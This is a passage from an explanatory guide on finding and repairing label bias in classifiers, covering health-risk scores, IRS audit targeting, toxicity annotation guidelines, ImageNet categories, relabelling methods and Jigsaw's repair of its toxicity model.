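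That simulation kept the old scores and swapped patients by hand. The researchers also replaced the label, training new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

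The tool's manufacturer then confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The count of chronic illnesses is still an imperfect label. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count probably understates their need, as cost does, though by less.

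*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for comparing labels before training the final model. The test trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, then uses the learning curves to estimate how many examples the network needs for each group of patients with a given label. If these numbers differ greatly between groups, the label may apply to different kinds of people in each.

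They applied this test to 1,024 patients' records from the health-cost data. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, one race needed about 39% more examples than the other. With chronic illnesses as the label, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test takes little effort, but it shows only that the selected patients look similar, so a label that is wrong in the same way for both groups would also pass.

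Checking the label before collecting better features makes sense, because extra features can do harm when the label is wrong. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are sicker but spend less on care. A model trained to predict costs will use distance to lower their scores, so adding distance makes the ranking worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recommends leaving out a feature like this, whose relationships with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs.

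### Tax audits

A label can also be accurate but reflect a questionable choice about what to look for. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, and its software does not use race to select audits. Yet in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They used about 148 million tax returns, mostly for 2014, and estimated taxpayers' race from their names and neighbourhoods.

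Much of the disparity was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low or moderate incomes. The credit is refundable, meaning the IRS pays out any part of it that exceeds the tax a person owes. The IRS's main selection program for these returns looked for people who had claimed refundable credits they were not entitled to, rather than for the largest total amounts of unpaid tax, which also include tax on hidden income.

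To find out whether this choice mattered, the researchers used audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, in which the IRS had checked nearly every line of the return. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax. They also ranked returns by the true amounts, as a perfect model would. Each method selected the same share of credit claimants as the IRS had, about 1.45%:

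| Method of selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model predicted reversed the disparity. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, and such mistakes lead to large overclaims of credits. The researchers suggest that one reason is the lower marriage rate among Black Americans, because a person generally cannot claim an unmarried partner's child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from business owners, few of them Black, who hid so much income that they seemed poor enough for the credit.

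The table also shows a second cause. Perfect knowledge of credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but the model that predicted them produced a gap of 1.75. The extra 0.67 points came from prediction errors that fell unevenly on the two groups. One likely reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims for children were more often missing the father's details when the taxpayer was Black. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, this is a difference in noise, and the repair is better data, so the system needed better features as well as a new prediction target.

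The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so these models are only stand-ins. But the model that predicted credit overclaims produced almost the same audit rates as the IRS's selection, which is good evidence that the choice of target explains much of the disparity.

Looking for total underreporting would also make audits of credit claimants nearly ten times as expensive if their number stayed the same. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for any other claimant. The researchers estimated that the additional tax found would more than cover the increase, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits until it had more trained staff.

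The IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings in a letter to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman. It said it would conduct far fewer mail audits of people who claimed refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was preparing to test two other ways of selecting returns.

New audits of credit claimants then fell by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. Fewer audits do not by themselves make the selection more equal. If the IRS had cut the 2014 rates evenly by 53%, they would have been 1.41% and 0.49%, and Black claimants would still have been almost three times as likely to be audited.

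One of the two trials selects returns by their business expenses, as the study suggested. In May 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS had no results yet on whether any of its changes had reduced the racial disparity, and had set no target for reducing it. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still concentrate on those two groups.

*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found another problem with how the IRS recorded audit results. If a taxpayer did not answer its letters, the IRS usually disallowed the claim and recorded the audit as finding an error. The IRS's own research suggested that Black taxpayers were less likely to answer. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it risked choosing people who do not answer letters instead of people who owe tax. The IRS agreed to also calculate its results with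 these cases excluded.

### Matching symptoms to repairs

Several causes can operate at once, as in the tax case, so the other tests are still needed after one is positive. The label tests should come before the learning curves, because the curves are misleading if the labels are wrong. The table includes two causes specific to labelled text: inconsistent annotation, and identity words that appear too often in toxic training comments.

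| Symptom | Test | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is large at one threshold and small at another | Apply several thresholds to the saved scores | Badly chosen threshold | Change the threshold |
| One group's inputs have more gaps or errors | Compare raw inputs, processed inputs and an independent measurement | Faulty data or processing | Fix the device, records or software |
| People with the same score differ by group in what the classifier should find | Compare them on a measure that does not come from the label | Wrong label | Predict something closer to the real goal |
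| Annotators give similar examples different labels | Have several people label the same examples again | Inconsistent annotation | Revise the guidelines and relabel |
| Harmless comments score high when they mention a group | Swap identity words and count how often each appears in toxic training comments | Identity words over-represented in toxic comments | Add harmless examples and retrain |
| A group's error keeps falling as its training examples increase | Draw a learning curve for each group | Too few examples (variance) | Collect more examples from that group |
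| More data does not help, but another kind of model narrows the gap | Train several kinds of model on the same data | Model too simple (bias) | Use a more flexible model |
| Neither more data nor another model helps | Compare outcomes among people with similar features, and look for clusters with large gaps | Uninformative features (noise) | Collect better features |

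## Revising annotation guidelines and relabelling the data

Some discriminatory labels come from records, and the repair is to predict something else, as with the hospital software that used medical cost as a proxy for need. Others come from annotators who misjudged the examples. The operator then has to find out why they went wrong, rewrite their instructions and have people relabel the examples.

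### How instructions create bias

Jigsaw's public definition required a toxic comment to be rude *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but Perspective's raters needed only one of the two. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are rude, 60 are likely to make someone leave, and 40 are both. Then 40 comments are toxic under the public definition and 120 are toxic under the raters' version.

The 80 extra labels may fall unevenly across groups. Sixty of them go to comments that are rude but drive nobody away, such as friendly swearing. If one group of writers swears this way more often than others, its comments get most of these labels, and the model learns to classify the group's way of writing as toxic.

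The part about leaving is also a problem because raters have to guess how other people will react. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxic posts can keep some readers engaged even if they drive others away. Raters will probably base their guesses on people like themselves.

Nobody outside Jigsaw can tell how much of Perspective's bias came from this wording, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, researchers can show that Perspective flags African American English too often, but not whether the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw caused it.

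### What annotators know about the writer

Many Black Americans use African American English, often when writing on social media. In this dialect, "his ass" can simply mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

They also trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets. It wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five such datasets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English.

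These results do not show whether the annotators or the choice of tweets was to blame. One of the datasets, for example, came from searching Twitter for terms on a list of hate speech. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the annotators. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each from three separate sets of crowd workers. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw the tweet's dialect, as estimated by software, and the third saw the writer's likely race. For the tweets in African American English, the shares of "yes" answers were:

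| What the workers saw | "Could be offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to me" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the declines are statistically significant except the one in "offensive to me" among workers who saw the dialect. This is good evidence that instructions change labels, since the tweets were the same. It is weaker evidence that the new labels are right, because nobody had reliable correct labels to compare them with. The instructions told workers that some words are usually less toxic when minority speakers use them, so part of the decline may just be obedience. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

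Showing a writer's likely race also has practical drawbacks. The software's estimate is sometimes wrong, and many users would object to a website that estimates their race in order to judge their comments. A guideline can define the dialect's words without including any information about the individual writer.

Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white annotators and liberal annotators rated tweets in African American English as slightly more racist than tweets with ordinary swearing, while Black annotators and conservative annotators did not. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Such annotators therefore tend to flag harmless posts by Black speakers and miss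 abuse aimed at Black people.

Hiring experts does not necessarily remove bias from the labels. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that experts and crowd workers have similar biases when they label hate speech, and that annotators need better training.

### Facts and rule violations

Suppose a website bans comments that contain obscenity, threats or insults. It can show annotators the rule and ask whether a comment breaks it. Or it can ask whether the comment contains any of the three, without mentioning the rule, and have software count every "yes" as a violation. Logically, the two procedures should give the same labels.

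*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from workers who reported only facts about an item with labels from workers who judged whether it broke a rule. The study used invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 crowd workers judged every item under each procedure. More items counted as violations when workers reported only facts. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments.

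Errors in reporting single features could produce some of this difference, because each rule listed three features and any one of them was enough for a violation. If annotators wrongly report an absent feature 10% of the time, they will report at least one of three absent features 27% of the time. But this does not explain why workers who saw the rule also reported the individual features less often, for 11 of the 12 features. Telling the other workers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

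Models trained on the factual labels were harsher than people who applied the rule. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels. For online comments, switching from factual labels to rule judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger language model. Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective as an example of a system that uses factual labels to enforce rules.

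This is a strong reason for an operator whose classifier enforces a rule to show annotators that rule, but the resulting labels are not necessarily fairer. The study counts rule judgements as correct because the classifier is supposed to reproduce them, and annotators may give the benefit of the doubt more readily to people like themselves, so the operator still has to compare the labels by group.

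### One standard or many opinions

People who read the same rule can still disagree about what counts as an insult. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of handling this disagreement. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one written standard even if they disagree with it. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own opinions, as in a survey.

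They tried both on 200 tweets about which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixty crowd workers in the UK, in three random groups of 20, labelled each tweet as hateful or not. The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
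| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The one-sentence definition was no better than no definition. Workers given only that sentence seem to have relied on their own opinions, so an operator who wants a single standard has to write it out in detail.

High agreement between annotators shows only that they follow the guidelines. If the guidelines defined every swear word as abuse, annotators would agree almost perfectly while labelling harmless dialect as abusive. The people who write a single standard decide whose view counts, so members of the affected groups should help to write it. Outsiders can at least read a written standard and object to it.

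A website that removes comments needs one standard, because it has to treat the same comment the same way every time. A researcher who wants to know how readers react should keep each annotator's answer instead of merging them into one label. This requires many annotators, because if five out of ten call a comment toxic, the share of all readers who agree could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

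Perspective's score was meant to predict how readers would see a comment, which calls for a survey, but websites used it to enforce their own rules. The score did not predict readers' views very well either. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that when Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of the participants agreed. Setting a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86%, while setting one for each demographic group improved it by only 22%. A person's group is therefore only a rough guide to what they find toxic, so one annotator cannot speak for everyone who shares their background.

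### Removing a category

Better guidelines do not help when the category itself is the problem. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that researchers have used since 2009 to train image classifiers, took its 21,841 categories from WordNet. The 2,832 categories for people included racial and sexual slurs, as well as descriptions that no photo can confirm, such as "debtor". A classifier trained on these categories would apply such labels to photos of people.

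In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), who included members of the ImageNet team, reviewed the list. Twelve graduate students from four countries marked 1,593 categories as unsafe, either because they were offensive in themselves or because they could offend when misapplied, as with religion or sexual orientation. Of these, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 depended on the context, according to The Art Newspaper (2019), which also reports on ImageNet Roulette, an art project by Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford that drew public attention to such labels.

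Crowd workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each category that was not offensive in itself brought a picture to mind. The median rating was 2.4, and only 158 of the 2,832 categories were both safe and visual enough to keep.

The visual test matters because annotators can agree on a stereotype. ImageNet's pictures of "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, and annotators agreed only on those. ImageNet had required more agreement for categories that were hard to picture, and Yang and colleagues think this made the pictures less representative. A category that passes both tests may still be unsuitable for a particular use, because "safe" means only that the word is not offensive. Yang and colleagues say that the ethics of classifying people need to be considered separately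 for each application.

ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 categories of people from the full dataset, though totals in later work imply that it removed 2,674 and kept 158. The removed labels remain in copies that people already have. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 published models that used some version of ImageNet. Only one used the 2021 version, although 20 of the models had been trained since its release. Twenty-four used the full 2011 version, which was no longer on ImageNet's website. They also found that much problematic content remained in the 2021 version. Crawford had criticised the original categories in 2019, so she was not a neutral judge, but the count of models does not depend on her view of the labels.

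### Rewriting a vague guideline

Suppose a news site has used this instruction: "Mark a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or likely to make people leave." The site's actual rule is that users may not abuse one another. It could replace the instruction with the following:

- **Question.** Does this comment break our rule against abuse?
- **Definition.** A comment breaks the rule if it threatens, insults or demeans a person or a group of people. Criticism of ideas, policies and companies is allowed. Swearing, slang, dialect and the name of a group are not abuse by themselves.
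- **Context.** Before answering, read the headline and the comment that this one replies to. A slur may be part of a quotation, or a word that its targets use among themselves.
- **Answers.** Yes, no or unsure. If you are unsure, say whether the context is missing, the language is unfamiliar or the guideline does not cover the case.

It also needs borderline examples, with reasons:

| Comment | Answer | Reason |
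|---|---|---|
| "I saw his ass yesterday." | No | In African American English, this can mean "I saw him yesterday" |
| "Your plan is idiotic." | No | It attacks a plan |
| "People like you should go back where you came from." | Yes | It demeans a group without using a rude word |
| "A man on the bus called me a dirty immigrant." | No | The writer is reporting abuse |
| "This film is so gay." | Yes | It uses a group's name as an insult |

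The examples pair comments that look worse than they are with comments that look better than they are. If all the examples were harmless comments in one dialect, annotators might learn to approve anything in that dialect, including abuse.

Without an "unsure" option, an annotator who does not understand a comment has to guess, and the guess becomes a label. The operator should send comments marked "unsure" to someone who knows the dialect or the context, rather than count them as a "no". If the share of "unsure" answers is 5% for most comments and 20% for comments in one dialect, the site needs more annotators who know that dialect.

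A first draft will have gaps, so the operator should try it on a few hundred comments and discuss the disagreements with the annotators. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes such a process, which alternated labelling with discussion sessions to define qualities such as respect and moral outrage. To test whether the new wording reduces bias, the operator can randomly assign annotators to the old or the new version, give them the same comments, and compare the results by group, much as Sap and colleagues did.

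### Choosing what to relabel

Before paying for thousands of new labels, the operator should relabel a random sample from each group to see how often the old labels are wrong. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give a formal definition of the problem. Let *Ỹ* be the recorded label and *Y*\* the label that the operator really wants. The labels are biased against or in favour of a group *g* if

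P(*Y*\* = *Ỹ* | *G* = *g*) ≠ P(*Y*\* = *Ỹ* | *G* ≠ *g*)

In words, the recorded labels are right more often for one group than for everyone else. This definition can miss a serious bias. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong in each group, but all errors in group A excuse abuse and all errors in group B condemn harmless comments. The two probabilities are equal, yet group B is much worse off. The operator should therefore count the errors in each direction separately.

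If the old labels are biased, collecting more labels with the same bias can make the classifier worse. Li and colleagues found this in experiments with methods that choose which examples to label next. Even methods designed to improve fairness had this problem, because they treated the biased labels as correct.

The comments selected for relabelling should include both "toxic" and "non-toxic" comments from the affected group, as well as comments from other groups for comparison. Relabelling only the affected group's "toxic" comments can remove "toxic" labels but not add them, so any abuse that the first annotators missed would keep its "non-toxic" label.

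Many companies can afford to relabel their data. If five people each spend 20 seconds on each of 10,000 comments, the work takes about 278 hours. At £16 an hour, the minimum that Röttger and colleagues paid, it costs about £4,400.

### Choosing annotators

Annotators should not see the old label, the classifier's score or one another's answers. People tend to move toward an answer they can see, so the new labels would repeat some of the old errors and look more reliable than they are. The operator should also mix the groups' comments, so that the annotators cannot tell which group is under review.

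Using several annotators per comment reduces random mistakes. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority vote of five about 94%.

However, voting makes a mistake more likely when most annotators share it. Suppose 70% of annotators misread a phrase as an insult. A single annotator is then wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 84% of the time. Perspective's labels also combined the judgements of several raters, which would not have helped if most of them misread the dialect.

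The remedy is to choose annotators who understand the comments. For African American English, an open call on a crowdsourcing site is unlikely to be enough, because people who do not speak the dialect are over-represented there. The operator can recruit speakers directly and test them with a few comments whose meaning is known. Testing is better than selecting by race, because many Black Americans do not use the dialect and some people who are not Black do.

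### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of comments to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 of 200 comments as abusive, but no comment is marked by both. They agree on 190 comments, or 95%, although they disagree about every comment that either considers abusive.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

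κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each annotator kept the same overall rate of "yes" answers but gave them at random. For the two annotators above, *p*ₑ is 0.951 and kappa is −0.03, so they agree no more than chance would predict.

Suppose two other annotators, Ana and Ben, label 200 comments as follows:

| | Ben: abusive | Ben: not abusive | Total |
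|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: abusive | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Ana: not abusive | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Ana and Ben agree on 30 + 140 = 170 of the 200 comments, so *p*ₒ = 0.85. Ana calls 25% of the comments abusive and Ben 20%. By chance, both would say "abusive" for 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of comments and both "not abusive" for 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so *p*ₑ = 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

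The operator should also calculate it separately for each group. Suppose 50 of the 200 comments are in a minority dialect:

| | Both abusive | Only Ana | Only Ben | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority dialect | 6 | 12 | 2 | 30 | 0.31 |
| Other comments | 24 | 8 | 8 | 110 | 0.68 |

Ana and Ben agree much less on comments in the dialect, and when they disagree, Ana is usually the one who calls the comment abusive. She calls 36% of these comments abusive and Ben 16%, whereas each calls 21% of the other comments abusive. One of them probably misunderstands the dialect. Kappa cannot show which one, and it could be 1 if both misunderstood the dialect in the same way.

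For more than two annotators, Fleiss' kappa corrects the average agreement over all pairs for chance. How high kappa should be depends on the purpose. Röttger and colleagues got 0.78 with detailed guidelines, which is impressive because they chose tweets on which people had already disagreed. Under descriptive guidelines, a low kappa may only mean that people have different opinions.

### Settling disagreements and keeping records

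When annotators applying the same standard disagree about a comment, one person or a small panel should decide the final label after seeing each annotator's reasons. That person, or at least one panel member, should know the dialect or the group concerned. Taking the majority label is quicker, but it can overrule the only annotator who understood the comment.

The panel should record why people disagreed. If one annotator overlooked a sentence in the guideline, correcting the label is enough. If the guideline did not cover the case, the operator should add a rule or an example and relabel similar comments that annotators judged under the earlier version. Annotators will still disagree about some comments, and the operator can leave these out of training or give them a label that reflects the split, such as 0.6.

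The operator should keep each example's old label alongside the new one, with the date, the guideline version and each annotator's answer. Later investigators can then trace a disparity to its source, which they cannot do with Perspective. Information about annotators' backgrounds is useful for the same purpose but sensitive, so the operator should store it separately and publish only totals. The corrected dataset needs a new version number, and the operator should tell everyone who has the old version that it is out of date.

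The test set needs new labels too. Otherwise, when the repaired classifier correctly passes a harmless dialect comment that still has its old "toxic" label, the decision will be counted as an error. Li and colleagues found that judging models by biased labels can make the more biased model look better, and can make the wrong group look disadvantaged. The test comments should be a random sample from each group, because choosing comments whose labels look suspicious would exaggerate how often the classifier fails.

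### Relabelling by rule

Sometimes nobody can judge the examples again, for instance because a bank no longer has the documents behind its old loan decisions. Researchers have proposed rules that automatically correct the labels of such examples.

Kamiran and Calders developed one of the best-known relabelling methods. They train a model on the old labels and use its scores to rank the people in each group. In the disadvantaged group, they change the labels of the highest-ranked people with a "no" to "yes". In the favoured group, they change the labels of the lowest-ranked people with a "yes" to "no". They change the same number of labels in each group, until both groups have the same share of "yes" labels.

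Suppose a bank approved four of five applicants from group A and two of five from group B:

| Applicant | Group | Score | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | A | 0.55 | Yes | **No** |
| 5 | A | 0.30 | No | No |
| 6 | B | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | B | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | B | 0.60 | No | **Yes** |
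| 9 | B | 0.40 | No | No |
| 10 | B | 0.20 | No | No |

Changing one label in each group is enough to give both groups a 60% approval rate. Applicant 8 had a better score than applicant 4, so the changes are plausible, but nothing in the data proves that either label was wrong. The method assumes that both groups deserve approval equally often and that the mistakes are near the borderline. It is also unsuitable for labels that record facts, such as whether someone repaid a loan, because changing them would falsify the record.

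*FAIRLABEL*, by Sengamedu and Pham, trains a model on the favoured group alone, applies it to the disadvantaged group, and changes a "no" label to "yes" wherever the model predicts "yes". An optional second step does the reverse for the favoured group. On artificial data in which they had planted the bias, Sengamedu and Pham report that the correction was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups, though it also wrongly changed slightly more labels. On three real datasets, the groups' selection rates moved closer together, but this is weak evidence that the right labels changed, because the rule's threshold can be set to make the rates nearly equal.

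This rule assumes that the same features mean the same thing in both groups. That assumption may be reasonable for income in a loan application. It would fail for the tweets, because a model trained only on white-aligned English would learn that "his ass" is offensive and apply that lesson to African American English.

Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, leave the labels alone and change how much each example counts in training. They assume that the true labels meet a chosen fairness criterion, for example that "yes" is equally common in every group. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows, with closeness measured by a standard distance between probabilities. It follows that the bias multiplied the odds of a "yes" by the same factor for everyone in a group, and the correction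 is to multiply them back:

true odds = recorded odds × *e*^λ

In the bank example, group B's recorded odds of approval are 2 to 3. Multiplying by 2.25 makes them 3 to 2, which is a 60% approval rate. If *m* is the multiplier *e*^λ, the training weights are

weight of a "yes" = *m* / (1 + *m*)
weight of a "no" = 1 / (1 + *m*)

With *m* = 2.25, each "yes" in group B has a weight of 0.69 and each "no" a weight of 0.31. Group A needs a multiplier of 0.375, which gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73. In practice the programmer does not know the multipliers in advance, so the software starts with equal weights, trains the classifier, and compares each group's rate of "yes" outputs with the overall rate. It then raises λ for groups below the overall rate, lowers λ for groups above it, and trains again.

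Jiang and Nachum proved that, under their assumptions, training with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of input count more than others. But bias rarely affects a whole group by the same factor. In the dialect case, annotators misjudge only comments with certain words. The weights would make every "harmless" label in the dialect count for more, including labels on abuse that annotators missed, and leave the wrong "toxic" labels in the data.

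| Method | What it changes | What it assumes about the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders | Borderline labels in both groups | "Yes" is equally common in both groups, and the wrong labels are borderline |
| Sengamedu and Pham | Mainly "no" labels in the disadvantaged group | The favoured group's labels show how to judge everyone |
| Jiang and Nachum | The weights of examples | They meet the chosen fairness criterion, and bias changed the odds by one factor per group |

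The operator cannot check any of these assumptions with the old labels alone. If people can still judge even a few hundred of the examples, the operator should compare their answers with the rule's corrections before applying the rule to the rest. More equal selection rates do not show that the corrections are right, because the rules are designed to equalise those rates.

### Labels from language models

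A language model can label a million comments far more cheaply than people can. Some content moderation models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, accept a written policy as input, so an operator could give them the new guideline. Hartmann and colleagues consider this better than a fixed definition of toxicity, but point out that whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition, and that people seldom track changes to it. They recommend publishing the model's settings and full instructions whenever a language model judges toxicity.

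A model given the guideline may still mislabel text written in a dialect. If an operator labelled the data with one of the commercial services tested in *Lost in Moderation*, the new classifier would learn that service's errors about minorities. Running the same model five times and taking the majority answer would not help much, because the model would probably repeat its mistakes.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained new models on those labels, and then used Perspective again to test the models. A model that had copied Perspective's errors did well because the test contained the same errors.

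An operator who wants to use a language model should therefore test it like a new annotator. People who know the relevant dialects first label a random sample from each group, and the operator compares the model's labels with theirs, group by group. Suppose the model wrongly calls 4% of harmless comments abusive in standard English and 15% in a minority dialect. Among 10,000 harmless comments in that dialect, it would create 1,500 wrong labels, all against the same group. The operator could let the model label the standard English comments and pay people to label the minority-dialect comments. People should still label the whole test set, because the operator cannot find the model's mistakes by checking it against its own labels.

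## Retraining and checking the repaired model

New labels or extra examples do not affect users until the operator retrains the classifier and releases the new version. Retraining can also do damage, because it may change the model's behaviour towards groups nobody had complained about. Jigsaw's repair of its early toxicity classifier is a useful case because the researchers published what they changed, how they tested it and what they failed to fix.

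### Why the word "gay" raised the score

The early classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues traced the error to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In test data from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also held for the training data, then

P(toxic | contains "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

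More than half of the comments containing the word "gay" were toxic, about six times the normal share. The labels may all have been correct, since people do use the word as an insult. But the training data contained few harmless uses of it, so treating the word as a sign of toxicity lowered the training loss.

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and checked each for the same imbalance. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" four times. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments, and "bisexual" was less common.

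### Adding harmless examples

The repair left the labels and the loss alone. It added harmless text containing the affected words, until each word was no more likely to appear in a toxic example than in a harmless one. If *n* training comments contain a word, *t* of them are toxic, and *p* is the share of all comments that are toxic, the number of harmless examples to add is

*a* = *t*/*p* − *n*

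About 640 of the 127,820 training comments contained "gay", and by the estimate above about 370 of those were toxic. That gives 370/0.096 − 640, or roughly 3,200 additions for this one word. For all the affected words, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages, which increased the size of the training data by less than 4%.

The researchers balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and this type of network is sensitive to length. If all the added non-toxic passages had been long, nearly all the short examples with "gay" would still have been toxic, and the network could have learned that the word is harmless only in long texts. In that case, "I am a gay man", which has only five words, would still have received a high toxicity score.

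The original problem was that harmless comments with these words were rare, so the added passages came from Wikipedia articles. Dixon and colleagues assumed that article text was not toxic. They checked this by having 1,000 passages labelled, and 99.5% were harmless. At that rate, about 23 of the 4,620 added passages would be toxic, too few to matter much.

Encyclopaedia articles are written differently from comments, so a network could learn that "gay" is fine in formal prose and still penalise it in a sentence that starts with "I am". Only a test on other kinds of sentences could rule that out.

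### The control and the two tests

Dixon and colleagues trained three versions of the classifier with the same network design. The first used the original comments, the second used those comments plus the 4,620 chosen passages, and the third, a control, used the original comments plus 4,620 passages picked at random from Wikipedia articles. They needed the control because any improvement in the second version might have come from adding more data, or more polite data, rather than from the choice of passages.

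They trained each version ten times. Training starts from random values and usually shows the network its examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different classifiers. A single run of each version could have made the repair look good or bad by chance.

One test checked whether the repaired classifier still worked on 31,866 ordinary comments held back from training. This test could reveal very little about the bias, because only about 160 of those comments would contain "gay".

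The other test used 77,000 artificial sentences, which the researchers made by writing phrase templates and putting each identity term into them. Half of the sentences were harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all ___". The toxic half is necessary because a filter that let through every sentence with an identity term would otherwise get a perfect score.

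### AUC

The main measure of quality was AUC, short for "area under the curve". If every toxic comment is paired with every harmless one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the toxic comment has the higher score. For example, if two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

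AUC needs no threshold, but calculating it separately for each group can miss a bias completely. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not. Within the comments containing "short", toxic ones still score higher than harmless ones, and the AUC is 0.93. It is also 0.93 for comments containing "tall" and for those containing "average". When the three sets are mixed, the AUC drops to 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments now score higher than toxic "tall" ones.

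The mixed figure reveals a problem but not which group it affects. "Pinned AUC", which was proposed to identify the group, is calculated on the comments about one group mixed with an equally large sample of all comments. In the example, it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other two words.

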